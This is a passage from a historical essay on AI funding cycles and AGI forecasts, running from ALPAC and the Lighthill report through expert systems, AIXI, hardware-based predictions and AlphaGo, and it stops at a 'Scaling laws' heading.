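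The case against machine translation was as much economic as technical. Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month on average. The US Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because of editing and production, while outside contractors took at least 65 days. Readers also needed about twice as long to read unedited machine output as human translations, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than twenty readers. A cheap, mediocre translation system might have sold commercially, but the committee considered only American government and scientific needs, mainly for translation from Russian.

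The committee also compared recent output with a 1954 demonstration and found the older sentences easier to read. Hutchins calls this unfair because the 1954 system's builders designed it for a restricted set of sentences, while the newer systems had to handle unprepared text. The comparison still illustrates how misleading a small domain can be. In a statement that accompanies ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), Pierce wrote that work with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive", and he recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on larger-scale research in computational linguistics.

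Machine translation lost substantial US government funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions still had projects. A group at the University of Texas continued until 1975. ALPAC did not cause all of the decline, since support for the Georgetown University project had already ended in 1963 and Harvard's project had closed in 1964. The committee's figure of $20 million for past spending is too high. Hutchins thinks $12 to $13 million is closer, after excluding foreign projects, conferences and computer equipment.

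### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of the whole field of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with several responses as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B covered devices and programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played games or stacked imaginary blocks. He called this category both "building robots" and a "bridge" between the other two. He found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C, but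 so little in B that he doubted whether AI was a single subject.

Lighthill judged general-purpose robots and programs most harshly. He found that work on coordinating a mechanical hand and eye had been discouraging everywhere, and that a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever". He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded when their designers built in a large amount of human knowledge about one subject, so in his view much of the intelligence was human. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which held a typed conversation about blocks on a table, but noted that even this tiny world had required a large computer and very sophisticated programming. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the program to a much wider world.

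Researchers had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed people by 2000. He reported a general view that nothing of the sort would appear in the twentieth century, which proved correct. He was less accurate on details such as handwriting recognition, which he thought completely out of reach for machines. Banks were using it on cheques in the 1990s.

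McCarthy's main complaint was that the three categories left out AI's own purpose, which was to study how problems can be solved and information represented, whether by an animal, a person or a machine. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist whose response the council printed beside the survey, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research. This criticism is fair, since a science can be worth funding before it helps other fields. But it does not answer the charge of slow progress, which McCarthy largely accepted. He wrote that too many papers described what a program had done without explaining how, that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had made predictions that failed, and that AI had been "only moderately successful". He also mentioned a £250 bet, which he later lost, that chess programs would improve greatly by 1978.

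### The cuts and their causes

Lighthill's survey destroyed confidence in AI among Britain's academic establishment, including the council that had commissioned it. Research continued on a smaller scale, with no major national effort until after a review in 1982. Failed promises were the main cause, but quarrels among researchers in Edinburgh's AI department and the university's pressure for an American computer had also given the council reasons to want an outside opinion.

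In the United States, most of the money came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). In the 1960s, the agency let the leading laboratories choose their own problems. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the agency kept moving towards projects with a defined use. The amendment arose from a dispute over military funding of science during the Vietnam War, and it also applied to physics and mathematics. Open-ended AI research would therefore have become harder to fund even if the founders' predictions had come true on schedule.

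DARPA's speech programme is a better example of disappointment. From 1971 the agency paid several groups to build systems that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy roughly met the target in 1976, but it accepted only a narrow range of sentences and ran far slower than people talk. DARPA did not fund a successor.

People now call the years from about 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter, a sharp fall in funding and interest after unmet promises. That description fits Britain well but the United States only partly, because the law and the agency's priorities there had begun to change before most of the disappointments. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause reduced funding.

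Some AI research did well throughout this period. DENDRAL, a program at Stanford, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings. It succeeded because its designers had given it as much detailed knowledge of chemistry as they could. Lighthill praised it but regarded this dependence on human knowledge as a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI. Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's designers, drew the opposite conclusion and set out to build more programs like it.

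## 1980 to 1993: expert systems, national AI programmes and the second collapse

After DENDRAL, Feigenbaum and others built expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists. Their narrow focus made a few of these programs good enough to be worth paying for. Although they were the most specialised programs AI had yet produced, they revived some of the field's most general ambitions.

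### How an expert system works

The rule base holds the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and the working memory holds the facts of the current case. A third part, the inference engine, repeatedly compares every rule's conditions with the facts, picks a rule that matches, and "fires" it by carrying out its action. The action usually changes the facts, so different rules may match next time.

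Suppose a small system checks orders for computers. A customer has ordered a disk drive, and the computer's only cabinet is full. The rule base contains three rules:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet.
3. If a controller has no place and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.

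On the first cycle only rule 1 matches, and the engine adds a controller. Rule 2 then matches because the first cabinet has no free slot for the controller, and the engine adds a second cabinet. Rule 3 matches next, and the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet. On the fourth cycle nothing matches, so the engine stops. Nobody specified this sequence in advance, and if the first cabinet had had a free slot, rule 2 would not have matched. In larger systems several rules often match at once, so the engine needs a way to choose between them, such as preferring the rule with the most conditions.

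An inference engine can also work backwards from a possible conclusion. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on infections, looked for rules that would support the conclusion and asked the doctor for any facts it lacked. Each rule also had a degree of certainty. If one rule supported a conclusion at 0.6 and another at 0.5, the second raised the certainty by half of the remaining gap to 1, from 0.6 to 0.8.

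Ordinary programs also contain knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, gave the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of knowledge about accounting and tax. But its programmers decide in advance how it will use that knowledge. A payroll system built on explicit knowledge could also answer hypothetical questions, such as how two more deductions would change someone's tax.

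### MYCIN against the doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the best test of an expert system against people. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose drugs for every case from a written summary, before anyone had identified the cause of the infection. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, shuffled the prescriptions, and sent them to eight outside specialists, who did not know that a computer had written any of them.

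The outside specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% of the five Stanford specialists' and 30% of the student's. MYCIN's prescriptions covered the treatable infection in every case. So did those of the doctors who had treated the patients, but they often gave more drugs than necessary.

The result was real, but smaller than "computer beats doctors" suggests. The best Stanford specialist scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 fewer than MYCIN. The test used only ten cases, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledged. A person had also already examined each patient, decided which findings mattered and written them up.

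MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. Its advice was good, but the program was inconvenient for busy doctors, and nobody had settled who would be liable for a mistake. IBM met some of the same resistance decades later when it sold Watson to hospitals.

### XCON and the boom

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large American computer maker, gained more by solving a more mundane problem. Its customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked each order by hand. According to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by DEC employee Polit, these checks held up production, and many attempts to automate them had failed.

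For this job, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a system that researchers called R1 and DEC called XCON. It completed an order and drew diagrams showing where to put each of the 90 or so components. McDermott (1981) wrote in *R1* that the program had enough knowledge of its task to recognise what to do at each step, so it needed little search. This detailed knowledge removed the combinatorial explosion, but it applied only to DEC's computers.

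XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980 and 2,500 by about 1984. By 1986 it had processed some 80,000 orders, reportedly with 95 to 98% accuracy. The usual figure for its savings is $40 million a year, which Muehlhauser quotes from a standard AI textbook, but according to a University of Auckland page, that figure was DEC's own claim. Another common estimate is $25 million. Either amount would have made XCON worthwhile, and the savings attracted other companies' attention.

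According to the textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, a total that includes robots, vision systems and special hardware. Most individual expert systems were modest, and XCON was famous partly because it was an exception. DuPont, for example, had 100 systems in use, which saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each.

### Three larger ambitions

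Japan announced its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1981 and began work in 1982. The project aimed to build a new kind of computer that would use many processors in parallel for logical inference, and would converse in ordinary language, translate, and interpret pictures. The Japanese government spent more than $400 million. By 1992 the researchers had built working parallel machines with hundreds of processors, but nothing that conversed or translated as planned, and Japanese manufacturers had little use for the hardware. The government offered the software free to anyone. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* describes the project's original goals as quietly disappearing.

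Fifth Generation planners promised a machine with several human-like abilities. This goal was more ambitious than a better expert system but less ambitious than AGI, because they did not promise to match people across the whole range of intellectual work.

The project alarmed other governments. Britain restored much of the AI funding it had cut after Lighthill, and American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The plan described machines that could see, understand speech and reason, but DARPA promised to deliver military equipment: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

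The vehicle learned to follow a test road at about the speed of a bicycle, in good conditions. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose text appears to date from about 2000, says that the Pentagon dropped the "smart truck" in 1989. The naval work produced planning software that officers used, and the programme paid for much useful research on chips and parallel computers. The programme partly succeeded as a plan for useful machines, but it did not produce the broad machine intelligence that was supposed to connect them.

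Douglas Lenat's Cyc, which began at MCC in 1984, was the only one of the three projects that openly aimed for human-like general ability. Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their subjects because they lacked common sense. His favourite example was a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles when given the details of a rusty car. The program had no rule that cars do not catch diseases, because no doctor would think of mentioning it.

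Lenat's remedy was to write down what everybody knows. His staff would enter facts by hand (for example, that people stay dead once they die) until the system had enough of them to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. He expected to reach that stage in about ten years. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

The staff passed the first figure without reaching the goal. In 1995 Lenat moved the project to a new company, Cycorp, and by about 2000, according to American Heritage, its database contained millions of descriptions and rules, such as that an animal's mother is its female biological parent. Cycorp found customers for the technology, but the system did not begin to teach itself. Every failure could be explained by saying that Cyc did not yet know enough, so there was no obvious point at which anyone could conclude that the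 idea was wrong.

Cyc was also unusual. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about profitable narrow systems. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The collection is incomplete, so three is probably too low, but the contrast with the 1960s is clear. The failure of expert systems in the late 1980s was mainly commercial. It is weak evidence about AGI forecasts because hardly anybody had made any in that period.

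### The warning in 1984

The phrase "AI winter" dates from the middle of the boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 American Association for Artificial Intelligence panel on whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who built XCON) opened by describing a worst case five years ahead, which he did not think likely. In it, Strategic Computing's vehicles and the Fifth Generation would fail, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

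Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most worried. He said that large companies were setting up AI groups whose members had often read a book and little else, and that when those groups disappointed their employers, company presidents would complain to the people who ran the Defense Department. He also described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems, believing that such a system took in everything a person knew and then behaved just like that person. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do this, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

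John McDermott disagreed, arguing that customers whose systems fell short would become better informed rather than abandon the field. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected a shakeout among the companies selling machines and expert systems, but he also expected government funding to continue and probably grow. When an audience member reminded him of the speech programme DARPA had dropped in the 1970s, he put the chances of a repeat at "nil". By 1988, according to *AI winter*, Strategic Computing had cancelled new spending on AI.

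Another member of the audience asked for expert systems other than R1 that were successful in practice. John McDermott, one of the people best placed to know four years into the boom, named several, but apart from those at DEC he could not say how much their owners used them or what they saved.

*AI winter* credits both Marvin Minsky and Schank with the warning at this meeting, but the transcript does not list Minsky among the speakers. He had grown more cautious since the 1960s, however. By 1982 he was calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken", as quoted in American Heritage. In a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, he and Schank argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They thought real advances would need new ideas in programming.

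### Why expert systems stalled

Builders of expert systems had to get the rules from human experts. MYCIN's builders found it useless to ask doctors for everything they knew, because doctors were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. Discussing particular difficult cases worked better, but it was slow and captured only the knowledge relevant to those cases. At DEC, experts sometimes disagreed about the best configuration. Expert systems showed that rules could sometimes reproduce an expert's conclusions, but the rules were hard to write, much as Dreyfus would have predicted.

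The systems were also brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly when a case fell outside their rules. McCarthy gave an example in 1984. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of dehydration first. A doctor would know to treat the dehydration, but MYCIN's rules did not cover it. The program also gave no sign that anything was missing, which made the gap worse, because people often notice when they don't know enough.

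Maintenance was the problem buyers had least expected. Polit thought it was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON. The company later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for this work.

XCON eventually grew to about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year as DEC's products changed. Wright (1993) called the effort of updating them the most serious drawback of the approach. This effort grew faster than the system did because rules affect one another through the working memory, and a new rule may fire in a situation that the writer of an old one never considered. The number of pairs that might interact rises from about 281,000 with 750 rules to about 19 million with 6,200. Most of these pairs never interact, but maintainers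 have to know which ones do. DEC designed a new rule language to make XCON's successor easier to change.

These difficulties also explain why a few thousand rules about computer cabinets did not lead to general intelligence. Each new subject needed its own experts and rules, and little of the work on one subject carried over to the next. Lenat hoped that a shared layer of common sense would change this, but he proposed to build that layer by the same slow method.

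The hardware business failed for a separate reason. Many AI programmers used Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the 1970s, so companies such as Symbolics sold expensive machines designed for it. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp well enough, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. These companies would have been in trouble even if expert systems had done everything their sellers promised, so their failure is weak evidence that the software didn't work.

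### What survived

These failures produced the second AI winter, which people usually date from 1987 to about 1993. Drew McDermott's worst case came partly true. The autonomous vehicle and the Lisp machine makers failed at roughly the same time as in his scenario, but some research funding continued and companies kept using expert systems.

Expert systems lasted best where the subject was narrow and people had already written down most of the rules, as in approving credit, underwriting insurance or checking tax. In the 1991 Gulf War the American military used DART, an AI planning program, to schedule transport. DARPA later claimed that, by the funder's own estimate, DART alone had repaid its thirty years of spending on AI. Sometimes a company benefited without installing a system. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University told the 1984 panel that a firm might analyse part of its business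 to build an expert system, then find that it now understood the work well enough to manage without one.

Much of the surviving work continued under other names. A man from a Fortune 50 company told the same meeting that his group was already replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI". Many programmers later sold the same technique as "business rules", and banks and insurers still use it.

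## 1988 to 2011: AGI gets a name, a formal theory and dates based on hardware

After the second AI winter, most researchers worked on particular problems such as speech or chess, and few admitted to broader ambitions. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes that researchers also avoided the subject of intelligence because it was old, difficult and politically charged, and because nobody needed a theory of it to write a program for a single application.

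### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper is about war, and deals mainly with machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Gubrud thought these machines and AGI might both arrive in the first few decades of the twenty-first century, and that rival powers would then feel pressure to start a full-scale arms build-up before the other side did. By AGI he meant a system that could replace human brains in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, whether or not it was conscious. Most people now use the term in a similar sense, but hardly anyone took it from him.

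Goertzel and his friends came up with the term again in about 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy everyone whose AI it left out. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors avoided "strong AI" because Searle had already given it a philosophical meaning, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name for a program like Deep Blue. Goertzel did not love the new term because he thought "general" was misleading, since any real system will be better at some problems than others. He recalls the book coming out in 2005, but it is dated 2007, the year Bergmann and Downie say he popularised the term.

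A community formed around the name. In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel says he learned at a 2006 workshop he helped organise in Bethesda, Maryland, how many researchers were keeping quiet about their AGI projects because of the "reputation risk". Annual conferences followed from 2008. He also says that a main aim was to attract money and collaborators for his own work. Hutter describes the same reticence, but he had written a chapter for Goertzel's book, so both men belonged to the small group that wanted to revive the subject.

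### Intelligence as a weighted sum

Legg was meanwhile trying to define general intelligence precisely. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts with an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses each part of it mathematically. An "agent" is anything that takes in information and acts on it, including a person or an insect.

The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The observation is how they landed, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Since the rewards define the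 goal, a range of environments is also a range of goals. To keep the totals finite, the full definition includes only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

Legg and Hutter include every such environment that a computer could simulate, even those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. The weight depends on *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Something with a simple pattern has a low *K* even if it is very long. A short loop can print a trillion zeros, for example, but a trillion random digits generally need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Each extra bit of *K* halves the weight. The intelligence of an agent π is then

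Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there.

Suppose there are only two environments, one with *K* = 3 and the other with *K* = 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024, so the simple environment counts 128 times as much. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1/1024. An agent that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 1/16, which is 64 times as much. Deep Blue similarly does badly on the full measure because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records how much reward each action has earned and usually repeats the best one.

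Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. A polynomial can also fit those four numbers and continue with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent, and that a measure of intelligence should reward it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance across many environments but rejects this conclusion. Without Occam's razor, Legg and Hutter would need another way to choose the weights, and different weights could produce a different ranking.

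### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score, now called AIXI, came before the measure. Hutter first described it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program. It considers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far, and gives a program of length *l* a weight of 2 to the power −*l*. For each possible action, it calculates the future rewards under each program, assuming it will also choose well later, and takes the weighted average. It picks the action with the highest average. It then discards the programs that the environment's response contradicts and repeats the process with the rest.

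In a simple case, only two programs are left, one 3 bits long and the other 10. Under the short program, pressing a left-hand button always gives a reward of 1 and pressing a right-hand button gives nothing. The long program reverses this. The weights are again 1/8 and 1/1024, so the short program is 128 times as likely. Pressing left has an expected reward of 128/129, or about 0.99, so AIXI presses left. If no reward comes, the short program's prediction was wrong, so AIXI rules it out and presses right from then on, having made one mistake. The full version of AIXI does this with infinitely many programs and plans to the end of its life.

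AIXI comes top because Legg and Hutter's measure is an average of rewards over all environments, with more weight on the simple ones, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that same average. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. Hutter also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the same is true of every agent, however foolish, because some computable environment rewards what that agent does and punishes the alternative.

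No computer can run AIXI. To know that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you have to know what all the shorter ones do. Some of those never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. A computer with unlimited time could get closer and closer to the right weights, but it could not tell in general when it was close enough. Even if somebody supplied the weights, AIXI would still face the combinatorial explosion, because it would have to examine every possible future.

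Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to a length *l* that run for at most a time *t*, and its running time grows in proportion to *t* × 2 to the power *l*. For programs of only 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, that means multiplying *t* by roughly 10³⁰. Much rougher approximations work on small problems. By 2011 one had learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. It was unusual for the same program to learn all three, but these games are far simpler than the world AIXI is supposed to master.

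### What the theory settled

Legg and Hutter's theory is a good answer to people who say that general intelligence is too vague to define. It is precise enough that critics can point to the term they think is wrong. The No Free Lunch theorem, which Chollet used against "universal" intelligence, does not apply to it, because the theorem weights all problems equally and their definition does not. So AGI can be a coherent target, at least if it means doing well across the widest possible range of problems.

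The theory does not show that anyone can build such a machine. AIXI, the agent with the top score, cannot exist, and the theory does not establish how close a real computer could come to it. Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". The measure also does not define a human-level score. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score, but suspected they might not do very well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. A machine could therefore be an AGI in the usual sense without scoring especially well on this measure.

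The weights also pose a serious problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms the "reference machine". Switching languages changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters when the programs are long, but it can greatly affect how agents rank. If a different language described the environment with *K* = 3 in 10 bits and the one with *K* = 10 in 3 bits, the specialist would score 1/8 and its rival 1/2048, so a change of seven bits would reverse the result.

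Legg and Hutter anticipated this problem. They allowed only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among those to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how much damage a bad choice can do by constructing a language in which one of the shortest programs describes a world that gives zero reward forever after any departure from some fixed routine. If AIXI starts with weights based on that language, it follows the routine for as long as the reward is reasonably high, so it never discovers that a departure would not bring this punishment. If the task is to predict binary digits and the routine gets only every third one right, AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin. With a suitable language, even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

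These languages are contrived, so the original reply is reasonable in practice, but nobody has found a principled way to say which reference machines are natural. Requiring that programs translate easily to and from some standard machine would still leave somebody to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though they think it may still serve as a gold standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still notes that with bad starting weights AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

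### Dates from hardware

The best-known dates of the period came from hardware trends rather than from this mathematics, which gave none. Forecasters estimated how many operations a second the brain performs, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find the year when an affordable machine would perform as many.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, set out his working in most detail. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, because it detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs did the same job. His figures were:

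- The retina makes about a million detections per image, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each, which comes to 100 million instructions.
- It handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

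In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec writes that the best desktop computers had reached about 1,000 MIPS by the end of the 1990s, so they had to become 100,000 times faster to match the human brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls a chart he made in 1974 showing that the cost of a transistor fell a hundredfold every decade. If computing power at a given price improved at the same rate, a 100,000-fold increase would take 25 years, until about 2024. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have this hardware in the 2020s.

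The second step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, which Moravec admitted was risky. But on an exponential trend, even large errors in the estimate change the date only a little. In the 1970s he had put the brain at 10¹² operations a second, a hundredth of his later figure. If computers improve a hundredfold per decade, that difference moves the date by only ten years.

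Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, relied on the hardware trend more loosely. In 1993 he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It had not arrived by 2023, when the thirty years ended, though 2030 has not yet passed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. He expected machines to pass the Turing test by 2029.

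Getting from any of these hardware dates to a date for AGI requires assuming that suitable software will be ready at about the same time. Turing did not assume this in 1950, when he treated programming as the main task left. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, describe how arguments like Kurzweil's support the assumption by listing parts of computing that have improved exponentially, such as transistor counts and disk sizes, and adding AI to the list. They note that people who group examples this way rarely justify it. They also had volunteers check Kurzweil's forecasts, which were surprisingly accurate, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate, and this made Armstrong and colleagues less inclined to trust his later forecasts.

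Moravec supported the link by pointing out that AI programs had tended to improve as researchers got faster computers, and that the machines available to most of them had been stuck at about 1 MIPS through the 1970s and 1980s. This is decent evidence that slow hardware had held AI back, but much weaker evidence that fast hardware would be enough, and Moravec does not seem to have thought it would be. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with 10¹⁴ instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty-five years after the hardware was due to become cheap.

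Moravec's hardware forecast turned out well. In 2022 the chip company Nvidia started selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second, and more at the lower precision that neural networks can use. An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but it is close enough for an estimate this rough. Kurzweil's target was much higher, and a $1,000 computer of 2020 probably missed it by a factor of a hundred or more. Neither result is much evidence about intelligence, since the same card can run a video game or a language model.

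Legg had read Kurzweil's book in about 2001 and found the argument from growing computing power and data persuasive. He came to expect AGI in about 2028, and in 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Giving probabilities was more careful than naming a single year, but it also made the forecast harder to prove wrong. By then he had a professional stake in the answer, because in 2010 he had co-founded DeepMind, a London company that set out to build AGI when most of the field still avoided the term.

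## 2012 to 2023: learning from data, scaling and the return of the goal

DeepMind set out to build AGI two years before the result that made neural networks respectable again. In 2012 most computer vision researchers still thought people had to design vision systems by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

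Later that year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples, and each program could make five guesses per photograph. The Toronto network, now called AlexNet, missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

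AlexNet used an old method called backpropagation. By the 1980s several groups had found this missing way to train a network's intermediate layers. For each example, it calculates how the error depends on every weight in the network, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It had worked badly on networks with many layers. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the three researchers explain that such networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had then. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights, or parameters, and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards of a kind sold for video games.

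The paper also predicted that results would improve if researchers simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets, and they did. By 2015 a Microsoft network had an error rate below 4%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task. AlexNet could only label pictures, but it did so without anyone having written down how to recognise a dog. Expert systems had stalled at the task of writing down what people know.

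### Two organisations with a general aim

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, described their mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. An early DeepMind program learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score, and on 29 of them it reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score. The program was general in that it used the same design and settings for every game, but it had to learn each game from scratch, without using what it had learned in the others.

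OpenAI (2015) announced its founding that December as a non-profit that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money. Sutskever was its research director, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. The Next Web put its funding at nearly $1 billion, though much of that was only pledged. OpenAI described existing systems as impressive but narrow, and expected researchers to keep removing their limitations until, in the extreme case, machines matched people on "virtually every intellectual task". It gave no date, explaining that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach (quoted in Fortune, 2015).

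Three months later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo unexpectedly beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly 4 billion sequences, compared with 810,000 in chess. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier Go programs, had guessed in 2014 that a win over a top professional might take another ten years.

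AlphaGo reduced the search with two neural networks. The first was trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it proposed a few promising moves in each position. The program then improved by playing against itself, and those games trained the second network to estimate who was winning, so the search did not have to continue to the end of the game. The first network had learned from examples to do something very like the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus had thought programs could not do.

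The result was narrower evidence about AGI than the publicity suggested. Go has fixed rules, no hidden information and an undisputed winner, and a computer can play millions of practice games in a few days. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with one method and no human games, but it trained separately for each. Even within Go, superhuman programs had weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program of the same type by slowly encircling its stones, a plan that a decent club player would have spotted.

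### Scaling laws

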